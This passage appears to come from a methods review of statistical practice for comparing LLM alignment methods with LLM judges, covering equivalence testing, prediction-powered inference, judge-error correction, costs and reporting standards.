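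Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times on each answer. This helps measure how often the verdicts change, but it is a poor way to detect small gains. With that study's main judge on AlpacaEval 2, five runs would cut the standard error of the paired gap between two methods' win rates by about 9% at most, if both win rates are near 50% and have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. Using five times as many prompts would cut it by 55% for the same number of verdicts. A sensible compromise is to repeat a sample of the judgements and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts. Neither repeated judgements nor new prompts replace several training runs per method.

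Papers should report win rates with and without length control, along with average answer lengths, because neither win rate is right in every case. They should also include at least one test that needs no judge, such as maths, code or format instructions. Such tests have revealed both losses and gains that did not show up in win rates.

### Testing for a gain and testing for a tie

A superiority test is used to check whether the new method is better by any amount. It succeeds if the 95% interval for the gap lies entirely above zero. A failed test doesn't show that the two methods are equal, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference.

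To show that two methods are practically equal, the researcher must first choose a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out gaps beyond the margin in both directions. The standard version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

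The first row below is AlpacaFarm's comparison of PPO with best-of-1024 under the simulated judge. The others are invented. The margin is 3 points.

| Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.5 | −3.1 to 6.7 | −2.3 to 5.9 | Neither a gain nor equivalence |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.5 to 2.5 | A real gain, too small to matter |
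| 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 to 8.9 | 3.5 to 8.5 | A gain larger than the margin |

In the AlpacaFarm case, the data are good evidence that PPO isn't more than 3 points worse than best-of-1024 (p = 0.03), but they don't rule out that PPO is more than 3 points better (p = 0.32). Someone who wants to replace an elaborate method with a simple one needs to show only non-inferiority, meaning that the simple method isn't worse by more than the margin. Best-of-1024, the simple method here, fails that test because of the second result.

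Showing that two methods are equivalent takes a lot of data. If two methods are equal, with win rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, an 80% chance of showing that their win rates are within 3 points of each other requires about 2,400 prompts. Showing that they are within 1 point requires about 21,000. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can only support a margin of about 5 points, so most published near-ties are unresolved.

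A poor judge makes equivalence too easy to show, because its errors shrink the measured gap between methods. The equivalence margin has to shrink in proportion, from 3 points to 0.9 if the judge picks the better answer 65% of the time. The researcher also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two methods are equivalent within some margin.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

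All these tests compare methods by the judge's preferences. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against treating them as human preferences, even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual measures, probably because an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a small systematic error looks statistically significant.

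Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the error with a small set of human verdicts. People and the judge both score $n$ prompts, and the judge alone scores another $N$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

$\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ is the human one, each 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first average is the ordinary win rate. The second measures how far the judge's verdicts are from the human ones, and adding it removes the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any sample size.

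Suppose the judge gives a model a win rate of 56% on 5,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, the model wins 116 times (58%) according to the judge and 100 times (50%) according to people. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 56% gives an estimate of 48%.

Unbiased doesn't mean precise, however. If the judge and the people disagree on 64 of the 200 prompts, the standard error is 4.0 points. Ignoring the judge and using only the 200 human verdicts would give 3.5. A refined version fixes this by mixing the two estimates:

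$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar s$$

where $\bar s$ is the human win rate on the $n$ prompts. The best weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts are related. In this example it is about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 49.3% with a standard error of 3.3 points. The 5,000 judge verdicts have made 200 human labels worth about 229.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no method can do much better. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, then any unbiased estimate that uses randomly sampled win-or-loss verdicts can make each human label worth at most

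$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many prompts the judge scores. They also proved that this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is right no more often than the tested model succeeds. If a model succeeds on 90% of prompts and the judge is right on 90%, then the judge's mistakes are as common as the model's failures, so a "fail" from the judge is weak evidence of a real one.

That condition fits tests with right and wrong answers better than it fits win rates, because a model with a 50% win rate succeeds on half the prompts and any useful judge is right more often than that. But the general limit still applies. When win rates are near 50% and the judge errs equally in both directions, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with human preferences 68.34% of the time. At that rate, adding the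 judge makes 100 human labels worth at most about 116. Doubling their value takes agreement of about 85%. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the value of human labels less than doubled for all six models.

Savings can exceed the limit when checking an answer is much easier than writing one, or when a strong judge scores a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts also helped somewhat.

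Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using for this correction when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Under the same assumptions, those values correspond to agreement of about 82% and 72%, so the judge with 68.34% agreement would be too poor to use. Arawjo's software also does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen is a statistical minimum and far too few for comparing alignment methods. Even with 200 labels for each of two methods, the gap in the example above would have a standard error of about 4.7 points if the samples were independent. That many labels would be enough to test a ten-point lead like PPO's under the simulated judge, but not a two-point lead.

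Another approach is to estimate the judge's two error rates and work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of good answers it accepts, and $q_0$ the share of bad answers it rejects. If $q_1 = 0.9$, $q_0 = 0.7$ and the judge accepts 50% of answers, the corrected score is 33%. With 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled by people, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from about 22% to 43%, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

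Using one set of human labels for every model requires fewer labels, but it works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on all the models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the judge's quality as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In one of the biology comparisons, shared labels produced a confident verdict in favour of the worse model. Alignment methods change the style of a model's answers, and style affects judges, so each method needs human labels on its own answers.

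### Cost, weak baselines and ideas that only tie

Judging a new method against seven baselines with language models would cost between $800 and $2,300. This assumes three training runs per method, 805 prompts, two judges and both answer orders, or about 77,000 verdicts at 1 to 3 cents each. The lower price comes from Ayyagari's full study, which produced about half a million verdicts for roughly $5,000. The higher price comes from Salinas and colleagues, who put the cost of evaluating one model on AlpacaEval at about $24. Human labels are affordable in small numbers: at AlpacaFarm's 2023 rate, 200 verdicts cost about $60 per model, though experts would cost far more.

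Training is the larger expense, since tuning every baseline can cost several times as much as the new method. A small group that can't pay for this can still make a narrower claim, for instance that its method beats DPO at the settings tested, without calling it state-of-the-art.

Sceptics can always object that the baseline could have been tuned better, but researchers can make this objection testable by publishing every method's score at every setting they tried. These scores show whether the baseline was still improving at the edge of the range searched. Researchers can also compare their baseline's score with those in other papers. DPO's win rate has differed by about 20 points between studies with the same model and similar data, so beating a low-scoring version of it is little evidence that a new method is better.

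Even under strict tests, a tie can be a strong result if the new method is simpler or uses fewer resources. DPO, for example, tied with the more complicated PPO in AlpacaFarm's simulation. The right claim for such a method is non-inferiority within a stated margin, together with the measured saving in time, memory or labels. A method that ties but uses more resources needs some other justification, such as better results on tests that need no judge.

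### Reporting proposals and current practice

Researchers have proposed several sets of reporting rules, which deal with different parts of the problem.

| Proposal | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ayyagari | At least five judge runs, judges from two families, published scores from every run, a paired test against the competing model |
| Arawjo | Confidence intervals, human labels, and significance tests corrected for judge error |
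| Lee and colleagues | A corrected score, with an interval that covers uncertainty in both the test set and the human labels |
| Fiedler | The judge's quality on each compared model, with intervals, before trusting a correction |
| Mahadik and colleagues | New tuning for each model and dataset, several chat benchmarks, and other tests to catch lost abilities |

Ayyagari's rules make a ranking more repeatable but don't include human labels, so a judge's stable preference for padding would go undetected. Lee and colleagues' correction addresses that bias, but Fiedler's results show that sharing its human labels across models can make a comparison worse. The safest way to compare alignment methods is to combine Ayyagari's paired test and second judge with separate human labels for each method and Mahadik and colleagues' tuning.

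Statistical practice lags well behind the available methods. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 papers introducing benchmarks reported any statistics. The figure does not cover papers on alignment methods, but those often report win rates without a margin of error for the difference. Arawjo also lists published papers from AI, language-processing and human-computer interaction venues that ran significance tests directly on judge scores. A search of the Association for Computing Machinery's library for "prediction-powered inference" returned only ten results. Use of the method is growing faster among statisticians. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

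According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce judge error, but often don't specify which methods to use. Limited compute also makes careful comparisons difficult. Mahadik and colleagues used two judges, eleven benchmarks and about 11,800 GPU-hours for training and evaluation, but had only enough compute for one training run per setting.
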